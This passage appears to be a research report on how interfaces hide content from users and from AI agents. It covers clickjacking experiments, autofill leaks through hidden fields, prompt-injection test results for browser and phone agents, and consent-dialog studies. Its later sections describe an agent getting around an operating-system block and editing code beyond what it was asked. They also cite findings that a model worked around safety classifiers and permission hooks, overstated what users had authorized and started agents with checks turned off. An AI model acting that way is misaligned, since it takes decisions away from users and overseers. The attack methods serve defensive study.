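| Double-click | None | 43 of 90 |
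| Double-click | Button inactive for 250 milliseconds | 2 of 91 |
| Double-click | Button inactive for 500 milliseconds | 1 of 89 |
| Double-click | Pointer must leave the window and come back | 0 of 88 |

The figures for undefended attacks probably understate the danger. Only about half of the comparison group tried to skip the advert, so the false cursor may have caught most people who tried. For 31 of the 46 people who escaped the double-click attack by not clicking in time, the window took more than half a second to appear. A better-prepared attacker could have loaded it in advance.

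The third experiment was a game of whack-a-mole with a $100 prize, in which players clicked on buttons as fast as they could until one of the buttons was Facebook's Like button. This game produced the top figure in the paper's headline range of 43% to 98%. But 83 of 84 players also clicked the Like button when there was no clickjacking and it appeared in full view as the next button to hit.

The team also counted the players who clicked the first time their pointer reached the button, since those players had probably not noticed what the button was. The combined defence in this table includes the freeze, the half-second delay and the rule that the pointer must leave and come back.

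| Defence in the game | Clicked at all | Clicked on first contact |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83 of 84 | 78 of 84 |
| Combined, no margin around the button | 76 of 77 | 42 of 77 |
| Combined, 20-pixel margin | 51 of 73 | 12 of 73 |
| Same, plus a 500-millisecond wait after the pointer enters | 45 of 73 | 3 of 73 |
| Same, with a 1,000-millisecond wait | 45 of 71 | 1 of 71 |

The strongest defences nearly eliminated unwitting clicks, yet more than 60% of players still pressed the button. Some said afterwards that they hadn't clicked it, although the logs recorded them moving the pointer around for several seconds before clicking. InContext gave these players a clear view of the button and time to look at it, but couldn't make them care what it meant while they were trying to win a game.

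### Who decides which controls are sensitive

InContext protects only the controls that a site has marked. Huang and colleagues reasoned that only the application can identify which of its controls need protection, and that marking them avoids the false alarms ClearClick produced.

Fred Andrews disputed this on a W3C mailing list in September 2012. He wrote that users have their own ideas about which controls matter and may want to keep those ideas private. They also install extensions that change how pages look, so a screenshot can differ from the site's version for good reasons. He suggested a restricted mode in which sensitive parts of a page could use only standard buttons and forms. Huang (2012) replied that this would exclude Facebook's Like button, PayPal's checkout and nearly every modern site. Hill (2012), an editor of the W3C draft on the subject, added that site owners loathe standard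 controls and reject them even when doing so greatly weakens security. Chrome has since adopted roughly what Andrews proposed in its permission buttons, but only for a few permissions that the browser itself grants.

His objection is stronger for agents than it was for clickjacking. Facebook is the victim of a stolen Like, so it has a reason to mark the button as sensitive. The charity in Ana's case gains from a monthly donation she hasn't noticed, and a dishonest charity would leave that box unmarked. Ana or the makers of her agent would have to treat recurring payments and home addresses as sensitive on every site.

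### Visible controls that people still misread

W3C's draft adopted InContext's main idea, that a browser should deliver a click to a protected control only if the control had been fully visible for a minimum time. *Clickjacking Revisited* (Akhawe, He and colleagues, 2014) tested whether that would be enough, using five browser games in which a fake Like button stayed fully visible for at least a second before the player clicked it.

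Each game exploited a different limit of human perception or movement. In one, players watched blocks fall in the top right corner of the screen while clicking in the bottom left, where the Like button then appeared. Another trained them to click, move and click again so quickly that they couldn't cancel the second click when the button appeared in the cursor's path. A third put the button just ahead of a fast-moving target, because people tend to see such a target as further along than it is.

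| Game | Players | Left after exclusions | Tricked, as a share of those left |
|---|---|---|---|
| False cursor that briefly veers away | 122 | 71 | 99% |
| Attention drawn to another corner | 103 | 86 | 55% |
| Trained sequence of clicks | 108 | 90 | 20% |
| Fast-moving target | 111 | 79 | 29% |
| Colour change as a signal to click | 124 | 62 | 53% |

The study had 568 participants, but the success rates of 20% to 99% exclude the 180 who said afterwards that they had clicked the button knowingly. The 99% therefore represents about 70 of 122 players. The exclusions also rely on participants' own accounts of their clicks, which Huang and colleagues had found unreliable. Even so, the attacks fooled many people who had a clear view of the button, which shows that visibility and a short delay don't guarantee perception.

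Akhawe and colleagues considered several remedies. Dimming everything except the sensitive control might draw attention to it, but an attacker can use the same effect throughout a game until players ignore it. A longer wait annoys users and doesn't help when the pointer is already resting on the button. They judged that only a second, confirming click gave strong protection, and recommended putting it in a random place so that players couldn't learn the movement. This protects people from clicking by reflex, but they can still learn to dismiss a confirmation without reading it.

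### Newer variants and their fixes

Yibelo (2024) published an attack called DoubleClickjacking, which resembles the double-click experiment of 2012. A page asks for a double-click and switches windows between the clicks, so the second lands on a sensitive button on another site. Rules about frames don't stop the attack because it doesn't use a frame, and SameSite cookies don't stop it either. Yibelo reported that sites were vulnerable by default. He also demonstrated the attack against cryptocurrency wallets' browser extensions and said it works on phones if the page asks for a double tap.

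Hurley (2025) describes two fixes that Yibelo suggested. Sites can add a script that keeps critical buttons disabled until it detects a mouse movement or a key press. Browsers could also support a new header that limits rapid switching between windows during a double-click. Any site can adopt the script immediately, but it protects only that site.

A keyboard version of clickjacking relies on people holding down the Enter key. *Attacker Techniques* (2024) explains that a page can open another site in a small window, using an address that puts the keyboard focus on a particular button. Sites can prevent this by giving critical buttons no identifier or a random one, so that the address cannot point to them.

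Attackers can also target the browser's own prompts. *Tricking Johnny into Granting Web Permissions* (2020) reports three experiments, each with 40 people, in which a fast clicking game led players to allow access to their webcam. The attack succeeded with 95% of players on phones, 72% on desktops, and 47% on a desktop browser with protection against rushed clicks. Chromium's *Security Considerations for Browser UI* tells the browser's developers to ensure that no page can cover any part of a new prompt. It especially emphasizes the notice that a page has gone full-screen, because a page that can hide this notice controls everything the user sees.

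Password-manager extensions have a harder problem, because they show menus inside pages they don't control. In August 2025, 1Password, which makes one, said this kind of clickjacking has no comprehensive technical fix. It added an optional alert before the extension fills in data, like the one it already showed for payment cards. The extension also fills logins only on the sites the user saved them for, so a hostile page elsewhere can't obtain them by hijacking a click.

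The Android attack Action Rebinding applies the timing trick to agents by changing the screen after the agent has looked at it and before the agent taps. *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents* (2026) reproduced the idea on desktops with a window that came to the front only after the agent's screenshot. With Claude Opus 4.6 and no defence, the click landed on the attacker's window in every trial. The proposed fix is to check the state of the interface again just before the action, but this check did not detect changes that a web page made within its own DOM.

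### Autofill and fields nobody sees

When a user chooses a stored autofill profile, the browser matches its contents to the form's fields by their names and labels, and usually fills in every field it can match. A newsletter form that shows only an email box can therefore collect a home address and a phone number from fields the page has hidden, without misdirecting the user's click.

*Fill in the Blanks* (Lin, Ilia and Polakis, 2020) tested six browsers against seven ways of hiding a field. All six filled in fields that were transparent, covered, shrunk to nothing, off the screen or outside the visible part of their container. Firefox filled in every hidden field. The other five skipped text boxes hidden with the two standard styling commands for the purpose, but didn't check whether drop-down menus were hidden the same way.

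The team then measured how common such fields are. Between 19 November and 3 December 2019, they visited the 100,000 most popular websites on the Alexa list and followed links from each home page to other pages on the same site. They used modified versions of Firefox and Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, to record which fields each browser would fill in.

| | Chrome | Firefox |
|---|---|---|
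| Sites with a form the browser fills in | 31,621 | 21,589 |
| Of these, sites where it fills in a hidden field | 1,843 (5.8%) | 5,295 (24.5%) |
| Pages with a form the browser fills in | 83,054 | 92,063 |
| Of these, pages where it fills in a hidden field | 2,776 (3.3%) | 8,760 (9.5%) |

The paper's abstract gives the 5.8% as a share of forms, but the team counted websites. The detection of hidden fields seems sound. When the team inspected 140 pages by hand, all 282 fields that the software had marked as hidden were invisible, and only 6 of the 546 it had marked as visible were marked wrongly.

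The figures don't show how many of these sites meant to deceive anyone. Some use a hidden field as a trap for bots, assuming that a person can't fill in what they can't see. Lin and colleagues found 272 sites in the Chrome data, about 15%, where every hidden field had a visible counterpart, which would fit that purpose. Mailchimp, an email marketing company, used such traps, and Chrome's autofill sometimes set them off and stopped real people from signing up. Other cases are harder to excuse, such as a Brazilian shop that asked for a postcode to calculate delivery costs while hidden fields on the same form collected the visitor's full name, email address and phone number.

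Firefox relied on its users to notice hidden fields. Before filling in a form, it displayed a message listing the kinds of data involved, using only five broad labels. If a form showed a box for the country and hid one for the street, the word "address" in the message would seem to refer to the country. On 650 sites, the hidden fields collected more specific information than the visible fields and the message suggested.

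Chromium-based browsers offered a preview instead, showing the stored values in the form so that users could check them before accepting. The page couldn't read the preview directly, but the styling of a drop-down menu changed only if one of its options matched the stored value, and the page could detect that change. With enough hidden menus, it could work out a phone number or card number even if the user then declined the preview. On a desktop computer, testing 100,000 candidate values took four to five seconds. If an agent previewed an action inside the page it was acting on, the preview would carry a similar risk of giving the page information before the user had approved the action.

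Lin and colleagues proposed precise labels, such as "street address" in place of "address", and browser checks for hidden fields. They also built a Chrome extension that either warns the user about hidden fields or removes them. It took 13 milliseconds on average across 500 pages. They expected any purely technical defence to stay incomplete.

### A wider test of password managers

In *Leaky Autofill*, Fu and Wang (2024) checked whether separately installed password managers do better than those built into browsers. They tested 24 separate managers and the built-in managers of the same six browsers, using 15 ways of hiding a field on forms for logins, personal details and payment cards. The managers filled in the hidden field in 58.7% of the 1,032 test cases, which excluded form types that a manager doesn't fill in.

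The managers filled in hidden fields most often on login forms, in 65.7% of 449 test cases. The researchers built the test pages themselves, so this figure doesn't measure how many real login pages have hidden fields that collect passwords. It also depends on which hiding tricks they chose to include. Across all forms, the managers filled in the hidden field in 45 of 207 cases for the three simplest tricks, and in 561 of 825 for the other twelve. A test with more of the obscure tricks would have given a higher overall rate.

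Built-in managers filled in 216 of 267 hidden fields, or 81%, and separate ones 390 of 765, or 51%. Fu and Wang express this difference as "4.07 times", which is a ratio of odds:

(216 / 51) / (390 / 375) = 4.07

The built-in managers were about 1.6 times as likely to fill in a hidden field. All of them except Safari's filled in hidden password fields no matter how the fields were hidden. Ten of the 30 managers did so as soon as a login page loaded, before the user had clicked anything.

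Firefox had a function for checking whether a field is visible, but its autofill never called it. Bitwarden looked for a visible password field first and filled in a hidden one if it found none, because, its developers explained, some two-step logins need this. KeePassXC's developers replied that a complete check might be very slow, and 1Password held that users who choose autofill are responsible for ensuring security. Lin and colleagues measured 13 milliseconds for their extension's check, which suggests that speed is a weak excuse for having no check, although the extension covered fewer tricks than a complete check would. Bitwarden's reason is stronger, because some legitimate pages do depend on fields the user can't see.

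Fu and Wang also recommended precise labels, and suggested using a model that understands images to find the fields a person could see in a screenshot. In 2024 that took about 18 seconds per request, far too long for a login. An agent that works from screenshots already does something similar at each step. Fu and Wang also described a proposal by other researchers in which the password manager types a random placeholder, and the browser replaces it with the real password only as it sends the request. A script on the page could then copy only the placeholder.

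### When the clicker is an agent

An agent can fall for the oldest form of clickjacking. In a case study from *A Systematization of Security Vulnerabilities in Computer Use Agents* (2025), a user asked OpenAI's Operator agent to enter a blog and summarize the latest post. The page had an "Enter the blog" button lined up with a hidden payment form from another site. Operator clicked the only button it could see and submitted the form, and the log entry looked the same as one for a person's click. The rules against framing would protect the payment site from a deceived agent just as they protect it from a deceived person.

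InContext's comparison of images can also protect agents, since it works the same way whoever is clicking, but it can still raise false alarms. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) tested defences for agents that detect fake cookie banners by comparing a page's code with its screenshot. Every false alarm came from mistaking a genuine banner for a fake one. ClearClick could ask the person who had just clicked, but an agent working alone has to stop or carry on despite the warning.

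For an agent, the test of temporal integrity should be whether the control has stayed the same since the screenshot the model used, however long ago that was. The half-second delay worked in 2012 because it lasted longer than a double-click and gave people time to notice the change. An agent doesn't notice anything between screenshots, and the model may take several seconds to choose an action. A fixed delay also does little for a user who is watching, because half a second is hardly enough to read a new button and stop the agent.

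Several defences, such as freezing the screen, dimming the surroundings and muting the sound, do nothing without a person because they work by directing that person's attention to the control. An agent that clicks at coordinates doesn't follow the cursor, so false cursors are unlikely to mislead it and a rule against them is unlikely to help. The script that Yibelo recommended treats a mouse movement as evidence that a person is present, but a harness can generate mouse movements too. The perceptual tricks also mostly fail against an agent, because it has no trained finger movements to exploit.

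The failures of autofill apply more directly. Ana's agent puts her address in the off-page field because the field is for an address and the agent has one. Autofill makes the same mistake for the same reason. A capable model might consider why a charity needs her address for an online gift, which autofill can't do, but it may also find a plausible reason, such as a receipt, and fill in the field anyway.

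The autofill protections that worked best don't depend on anyone seeing the field. Password managers tie each password to the site it belongs to. Browsers store payment cards separately from contact details, so filling in a name and address doesn't also release a card number. An agent's harness could apply the same limits to the data it gives the model and replace the most sensitive values with placeholders. Ana's address is harder to protect this way, because she may have good reasons to give it to a site she has never visited. A placeholder would keep the page's scripts from copying the address as the agent typed it, but somebody would still have to decide whether the charity should receive it.

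## Tests of agents on interfaces that hide content from the user

Ana's donation form shows what can go wrong when an agent reaches parts of a page that its user can't see. Several tests have measured how often such failures happen. Most of these tests involve an attacker who plants content for the agent to find.

### Anthropic's browser tests

Anthropic tested its Chrome extension against prompt injection attacks before letting 1,000 subscribers try it in August 2025. Anthropic's *Piloting Claude for Chrome* describes 123 test cases covering 29 scenarios. The attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without safeguards and 11.2% of the time with the safeguards Anthropic had prepared for the pilot.

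In one attack that worked at first, an email posing as a message from the user's employer asked for emails to be deleted and claimed no further confirmation was needed. Claude deleted them without asking. The attack worked because Claude was going through the inbox alone. It did not depend on hiding anything from the user, who could have read the whole email by opening it.

A separate "challenge" set covered four types of browser-specific attack, including form fields that exist in the DOM but are invisible to people, and instructions in a page's URL or tab title. The URL and title are on the user's screen, though few people read them closely. The new safeguards reduced the attack success rate on this set from 35.7% to 0%.

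The hidden fields are the closest thing in these tests to Ana's off-page address box, so the 0% is encouraging, but it is hard to know how reliable that result is. Anthropic didn't give the number of attempts. A rate of 35.7% matches 5 successes in 14, so the set may have been small, and with no successes in 14 attempts the true rate could still be as high as about 19%. Anthropic also didn't say whether the fields contained instructions or only asked for data. This matters because some of its safeguards look for suspicious instructions, and a box labelled "Address" contains none.

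Anthropic ran all these tests in the extension's autonomous mode, in which Claude skips most of the confirmations it would otherwise ask for. The results therefore measure how well the model and its filters block attacks with little human oversight, and can't show how many of the successful attacks a person would have stopped.

### From one attack in four to almost none

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, it published results against a tougher opponent. Instead of running a fixed list of cases, an automated attacker tried and combined techniques known to work, with 100 attempts in each test environment. Anthropic reported these success rates, each based on roughly 2,200 to 3,200 attempts:

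| Model | No safeguards | Safeguards from the extension's first release | Improved safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 | 13.8% | 10.7% | 2.0% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8% | 10.8% | 1.9% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 12.0% | 11.1% | 2.4% |
| Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% |

The middle column shows that fixed tests can overstate how well safeguards work. The first safeguards cut the attack success rate by more than half in August's fixed test, but by between 5% and 22%, depending on the model, against an attacker that could adapt. The improved safeguards did far better and made more difference than the choice of model. They include classifiers, which are separate programs that scan whatever the model is about to read for hidden text, manipulated images and deceptive controls.

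A rate per attempt can also make an agent sound safer than it is against someone persistent. If every attempt had an independent 1.4% chance, an attacker with 100 attempts would succeed at least once about 76% of the time:

1 − (1 − 0.014)^100 ≈ 0.76

The real figure is probably lower, because successful attacks cluster on the pages that are easier to attack. Anthropic described a rate of about 1% as a meaningful risk.

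The rates then fell further. The main sources for 2026 are system cards, the reports AI companies publish on their tests of new models. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a set of notes on the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives one successful browser attack in 148 with no safeguards in place. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* cites the card for Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, as showing that no attack succeeded in any of 129 browser scenarios. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every prompt injection test it included, but also found Opus 5.5 more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions.

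These numbers aren't directly comparable, since Anthropic changed the scenarios and the attacker between tests. Zero successes in 129 scenarios is also compatible with a true rate of about 2%. On a more general benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan, attackers who had 15 attempts succeeded against Opus 5 in 2.0% of cases, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8, according to The Decoder. Even with these caveats, the success rate clearly fell by a large amount in a single year.

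Comparisons between companies are harder. In early 2026, VentureBeat found that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.2 included scores on prompt injection benchmarks but didn't separate the scores for browsers from those for other settings, and that Google's card for Gemini 3 gave improvements relative to earlier models but not the underlying success rates.

If models now resist nearly all planted instructions, the case for a visibility rule has to rest on mistakes that agents make when nobody has planted an instruction, like the one Ana's agent makes with her address. We can learn little about such mistakes from a low rate of successful injections.

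### Tests on phones with planted content

In a November 2026 study on Android phones, Li and colleagues tested whether hidden content can mislead an agent that works only from screenshots and so receives the same picture as its user. In their scenario, the attacker publishes an app with misleading content built in. The attacker doesn't know what users will ask their agents to do, and the content stays the same after release. The attack succeeds if the agent presses a decoy button the attacker has added. In the experiments, the decoys did nothing harmful.

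For agents that read a text description of the screen, the researchers put the misleading content in the app's accessibility information, where a sighted user wouldn't see it. For agents that use screenshots, they used very faint text, which people tend to miss but a screenshot preserves exactly. They also used the cutout for the front camera. On some phones, an app can draw in that area, and the camera covers part of what it draws, but a screenshot shows all of it.

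The team took 13 open-source apps from AndroidWorld, a benchmark for phone agents, and expanded the benchmark's tasks to 546. The tasks fell into four groups: the original tasks, reworded versions of them, new tasks that the apps could perform, and requests that an app couldn't fulfil, such as asking a note-taking app to transfer money. The team used 40% of the tasks in the first three groups to refine the planted content and kept the rest, along with all the impossible requests, for the evaluation.

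The researchers used two tests to measure how often agents were misled. In the static test, they gave the agent an altered screenshot or text description and checked whether its first action was to press the decoy. In the dynamic test, they installed the altered app on a phone or an emulator and gave the agent five steps. They ran each task three times and counted the agent as misled if it pressed the decoy in at least two runs. Across all combinations of agent, model and type of task, agents were misled an average of 77.4% of the time in the static test and 67.2% in the dynamic test.

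Averaging the published results separately for each of the five agent frameworks gives:

| Framework | What the model receives | Static test | Running apps |
|---|---|---|---|
| DroidBot-GPT | Text | 57.8% | 45.8% |
| AutoDroid | Text | 86.8% | 74.7% |
| T3A | Text | 74.8% | 64.1% |
| AppAgent | Screenshots | 74.3% | 67.0% |
| M3A | Both | 92.0% | 84.4% |

AppAgent, the only framework that relied on screenshots alone, did no better than the average. M3A, which combined screenshots with text, did worst. The frameworks differ in too many other ways to attribute this to what each one reads, and the three text-based ones were nearly 30 points apart in running apps. But the results don't support the idea that screenshots make an agent safe.

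When a request was impossible, the agents should have stopped and told the user that the app couldn't do it. In running apps, they instead pressed the decoy in 67.7% of these cases, about as often as on ordinary tasks. In separate tests of each kind of lie, false claims about the state of the app were the most effective. They misled agents 42.3% of the time, compared with 11.7% for content that merely recommended the decoy. Agents seem less likely to question a claim that something isn't ready than to question an advertisement.

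### Reasoning did not help the model tested

One might expect a model that thinks for longer to see through such a trick. The researchers checked this with a single combination, the text-based AutoDroid running Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, at four levels of reasoning. These are the rates in running apps:

| Reasoning level | Tasks the app supports | Requests the app can't fulfil |
|---|---|---|
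| Minimal | 43.3% | 46.3% |
| Low | 56.7% | 65.5% |
| Medium | 72.1% | 81.4% |
| High | 79.1% | 81.4% |

Li and colleagues suggest that a model which reasons for longer returns to the planted text repeatedly and treats it as evidence each time. That would fit the kind of lie that worked best, a false statement that the app needs some preparation. This statement gives a model that plans carefully a reason to press the decoy, while a model that plans less may skip it and press the button it was asked to press.

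More reasoning nearly doubled the failure rate of the small Gemini model, but that result may not extend to other models. *Prompt Injection Robustness* gives Anthropic's success rates for attacks on agents operating a computer. Single attempts against Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 17.8% of the time with extended thinking and 20.0% without it. The figures were 12.0% and 14.4% for Sonnet 4.6, and 0.43% and 0.39% for Mythos Preview. Extended thinking thus helped the two weaker Claude models a little and made practically no difference for Mythos Preview. How a company has trained its model to treat text on the screen probably matters more than how long the model reasons about it.

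### What people noticed

The study also tested whether people would notice the faint text. Of 195 participants, 186 looked at screenshots in a questionnaire. At first, 88.7% reported nothing unusual. The others mentioned things like a missing back button, but none mentioned the text.

When the researchers then told them where to look, 37.1% still couldn't see the text, and about 21.5% could see it only after brightening the image or zooming in. Even at six times magnification, 35.5% couldn't see it. The other nine participants used the altered app on their own phones. All completed their task without noticing the text, and only two could faintly see it when told where it was.

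The participants weren't supervising an agent, and someone who expected a trick might look harder. But some participants failed even after a hint, which suggests that looking harder would help only some of them. The more realistic test condition also had only nine participants. The study tested only whether people noticed the text, so it doesn't show whether a user who saw the agent press an odd button would have stopped it. The first of the four conditions for a user's view to offer protection had already failed for a large share of participants, because the screen didn't really display the text to them.

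### Why a screenshot is not what a person sees

A screenshot records the values that the software sends to the display. What the user sees also depends on the display's brightness, the hole for the camera, any sunlight in the room, and the user's ability to distinguish similar shades. None of these affect a model that receives the image file. Restricting an agent to screenshots therefore keeps it from seeing undisplayed fields and off-screen controls, as it did in Ana's case, but the agent still receives everything that the software drew and the user couldn't make out.

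The software checks described earlier could also miss a decoy behind the camera, because it is covered by hardware. To catch it, the harness would have to look up where the phone's cutout is and treat that area as covered. The contrast test would catch the faint text only if the harness tested the text the agent reads as well as the controls it uses.

A simple countermeasure is to blur or shrink the screenshot before the model receives it. In the team's logs, Gemma 4 E4B, a small Google model, often ignored the faint text, possibly because the image had already lost detail. A blurrier view makes the agent more like a human in missing faint text, but the agent will also misread small print and miss small checkboxes that the user may see clearly.

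The high success rates call for some caution because the main tests used GPT-4o, from 2024, and two small models, Qwen3.5-Flash and Gemma 4 E4B. The researchers left out the results for AppAgent with Gemma because that combination completed only 4.2% of its tasks even without an attack. Given how far attack success rates on Anthropic's models fell between 2025 and 2026, the strongest current agents would probably press the decoy much less than 67% of the time. The gap between the screenshot and what the user sees on the display would remain, because it comes from how phones and human eyes work. A model with sharper vision might read faint text more reliably.

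### Hidden form fields and altered pictures

Attacks through planted form fields predate all of these tests. In Environmental Injection Attack (2024), the attacker adds elements with persuasive text near a page's genuine form fields, so that an agent types the user's personal data into the attacker's field. The paper was an early demonstration that a form could collect data from an agent without the user's knowledge, much as hidden fields had collected data from browser autofill a few years before.

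In *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution*, Han, Li and colleagues (2026) compared their own attack with three older ones, including this one. They counted an attack as successful only if the browser carried out the action the attacker intended, which is stricter than checking what the model wrote. The strongest of the three older attacks had an average success rate of 17.4%.

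Their new attack had an average success rate of 91.9% on 2,250 tasks, across four agent configurations and six models. Without using hidden fields or text, the attacker alters a single image, such as a product's picture in a list, so that the agent picks that product. The attacker needs full access to the agent's code and to an openly available model while preparing the image, though the images also worked on some models that the team hadn't used to prepare them. The success rate is therefore more a worst-case result than an estimate of everyday risk.

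A visibility rule would allow the agent's click, because the product is in full view. The user can see the picture, the button and the agent's choice, but not the property of the picture that caused the choice. If Ana had asked for the best-value kettle, she would see her agent choose a kettle and have no obvious reason to object. Three existing defences had little effect, and defences adapted to the attack worked only when they also made the agents substantially worse at ordinary tasks.

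### Agents that leave the visible interface on their own

An agent can also use a route its user can't see simply because that route is available. Simon Willison, a software developer, describes an example from June in *Claude Fable is relentlessly proactive* (2026). He had noticed an unwanted scrollbar in a dialog of a web application he was working on. He gave Claude Fable 5 a screenshot, asked it to look at the application's dependencies to find the cause, and left his desk. Claude was running in a terminal, where it could execute commands and edit files.

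When he came back, a browser window opened on his screen and the dialog appeared. This puzzled him because the dialog opens only after a click or a keyboard shortcut. He hadn't told Claude to automate a browser, and he didn't think Claude could press keys in one.

Claude was working in a folder with the application's source code and had started its own copy of the application. It edited the page templates to add a script that simulated the shortcut 1.2 seconds after the page loaded, and the page responded as if someone had pressed the key. To measure the text box, Claude wrote a small web server on Willison's computer and added another script that sent the measurements there. When the operating system blocked one method of identifying browser windows for a screenshot, Claude found another that worked.

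Partway through, a safety filter switched the session to Claude Opus, which continued with the same techniques, found the cause and tested a fix consisting of two lines of styling. At full prices, the session would have cost about $12.

Willison watched part of this on his own screen. The dialog he saw in the browser was real, but nothing on the screen showed how it had been opened. He worked that out later from the record of commands and from a report he asked Claude to write about its methods. In this case, even an expert who was paying attention learned far more from the record of the agent's actions than from watching the interface.

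### Useful initiative and broken instructions

Nothing in Willison's account suggests that Claude broke a rule. He had given it access to the terminal and set no limit on browser use, and most of what it did served the task, in a development copy of the software. Two of its actions are less clear cases. He had asked it to look for a cause, and it edited templates to do so. It also got around a block by the operating system, although the block came from a general setting and not from a decision Willison had made about this task. Willison concluded that he needed to restrict such agents, because one compromised by a prompt injection could use the same resourcefulness to steal data.

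Whether an agent's workaround is acceptable depends on what the user or the developer has said, and the action itself may look identical either way. Suppose a calendar on the charity's page won't open, so Ana's agent sets the date with a script, and the page then shows the date she wanted. Most people would call that helpful. But if Ana had told the agent to use only controls she could see, running the same script would break her instruction, even though the donation came out the same. She could then no longer rely on that instruction in cases where breaking it would lead to a worse outcome.

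Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, reports behaviour closer to the second case. While monitoring internal use of the model, Anthropic found rare cases in which it worked around safety classifiers or broken permission hooks (code that runs before an action and can block it or require approval). Sometimes the model overstated what the user had authorized. In very rare cases, it started other agents with permission checks turned off. Anthropic judged that the model was trying to finish the user's task in these cases and had no aim of its own.

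When an approval hook breaks, the agent can't approve the action on the user's behalf, even if the user might have allowed it. The user has lost the chance to object, and an agent that carries on replaces the user's decision with its own guess. Overstating the authorization is worse, since anyone who later reads the record would find a permission that nobody gave.

Together, these cases made up less than 0.01% of the model responses that Anthropic monitored. The chance of encountering one is higher over a long task, which involves many responses. If the cases were spread evenly, a task with 60 responses would include one less than 0.6% of the time, which is rare but not negligible for someone who runs agents all day. The 0.01% figure comes from use by Anthropic's own staff, whose work may differ from that of people booking trips or filling in forms. It also counts only cases the monitoring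 caught, and the same card describes the model as among the most capable Anthropic has tested at completing covert side tasks without detection.

Newer models appear to respect limits better. Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 less likely than earlier models to ignore explicit constraints, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes Opus 5.5 as much less likely than other recent models to act outside its given boundaries. These results come mostly from simulated scenarios and may not hold for agents that use graphical interfaces.

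Behaviour that a model learns in conversation may not carry over when it operates software. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.6 wrote mustard gas instructions in an Excel spreadsheet* describes a test in which the model used a spreadsheet program to produce content that it rarely or never produced in conversation. Anthropic concluded that its standard alignment training was probably less effective in graphical settings, and Opus 4.5 had shown similar results. These tests involved users making harmful requests, not agents bypassing visible controls. Still, a developer who tells an agent to use only visible controls should test that instruction in the browser, with at least one task that is easier to finish by breaking the instruction.

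## Experiments on confirmation dialogs

An agent can stop before an important action, describe it and wait for the user's approval. In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) examined 21 production agent systems as of April 2026 and found that 15 ask for approval while the agent is running. The request is in plain view, unlike hidden fields and faint text, so whether it protects the user depends on whether they read and understand it. These are the second and third of the four conditions for Ana's view to protect her.

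### Consent as a reflex

*Trained to accept?* (Böhme and Köpsell, 2010) reports a field experiment in which 80,000 users of an online privacy tool saw a consent dialog in one of 12 versions. Polite wording made people less likely to consent, and so did button labels that presented the decision as voluntary. Findings in social psychology would have predicted that politeness increases consent. The researchers' explanation is that people have clicked through so many licence agreements that they blindly accept whatever resembles one. A polite dialog with unusual buttons looks less like a licence agreement, which presumably gave some users time to notice that they could refuse.

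Android's permission requests were a harder test because they contained information that people could use. In 2011, Android showed a list of an app's permissions just before installing it, and the user could accept them all or cancel. In *Android Permissions*, Felt, Ha and colleagues (2012) surveyed 308 Android users and observed 25 others in person. They asked the second group to find and install a coupon app on their own phones and, after each person had passed the permissions page, asked what had been on it. Of the 24 people whose results counted, 4 had looked at the permissions, 10 knew that the page listed permissions but hadn't looked this time, and 10 didn't know the list existed. A similar share of survey respondents, 17.5%, said they had looked at permissions during their last installation.

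People who looked at permissions often misunderstood them. In the survey, 302 people each answered three multiple-choice questions about what a permission allows, and 8 got all three right. The permission to make phone calls appeared under a large heading, "Services that cost you money". Thirty people correctly answered that the app could place calls, but 27 thought it could charge purchases to their credit card. They seem to have read the heading and guessed the rest. An agent's request that says only "make a payment" or "share information" leaves users to guess in the same way.

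Some results were more encouraging. Just over half of the answers contained at least one correct choice, and a fifth of the people observed in person could describe cancelling an installation because of permissions. But about 90% of apps showed a permission warning, and three of the ten people who knew about the list but didn't look at it said they used to read it. One participant had worried about apps that requested her location until she saw how many did.

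### Warnings that most people heed

Results like these encouraged a belief among security researchers that users ignore every warning. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) tested this belief by measuring how often people clicked through browser warnings. It used data on 25.4 million warnings that Chrome and Firefox had shown to people who shared their usage data. These warnings fill the page and advise against continuing, but the user can continue anyway.

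| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Site spreads malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Site is a phishing page | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Browser can't confirm the site's identity | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Most people turned back at five of the six warnings. The malware and phishing warnings were almost always correct, but harmless sites that are badly configured often trigger identity warnings. Earlier research had found that a fifth of the thousand most popular secure sites triggered a false identity warning. Clicking through these warnings was therefore often reasonable, but people who learn that a warning is usually false will also click through it when the danger is real.

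The gap between 33% and 70% partly reflects how often each browser repeated its warnings, as well as their design. Firefox remembered a user's decision to trust a site, while Chrome warned again on every visit. Someone who turned back at one site and visited another nine times would have clicked through 50% of warnings in Firefox and 90% in Chrome. Chrome also blocked some important sites outright, which could account for up to 15 points of the gap. Design still matters, since the share of people who heeded Chrome's identity warning rose from 37% to 62% after Google redesigned it.

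Extra clicks did little to stop people from bypassing browser warnings. Firefox's identity warning took three clicks to bypass, and 84% of the people who made the first two also made the third. People bypassed Chrome's malware warning more often than Firefox's, even though Chrome's took two clicks and Firefox's took one. Akhawe and Felt suggest that people decide once and then click as often as necessary. The second click that researchers recommended as a defense against clickjacking can still catch an accidental click, but it probably won't make anyone reconsider.

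People also rarely looked for more information. They opened the explanation in Chrome's identity warning 1.6% of the time, and nobody in the sample opened Firefox's "Technical Details". If an agent's request puts the recurring charge behind a "show more" link, hardly anyone will see it.

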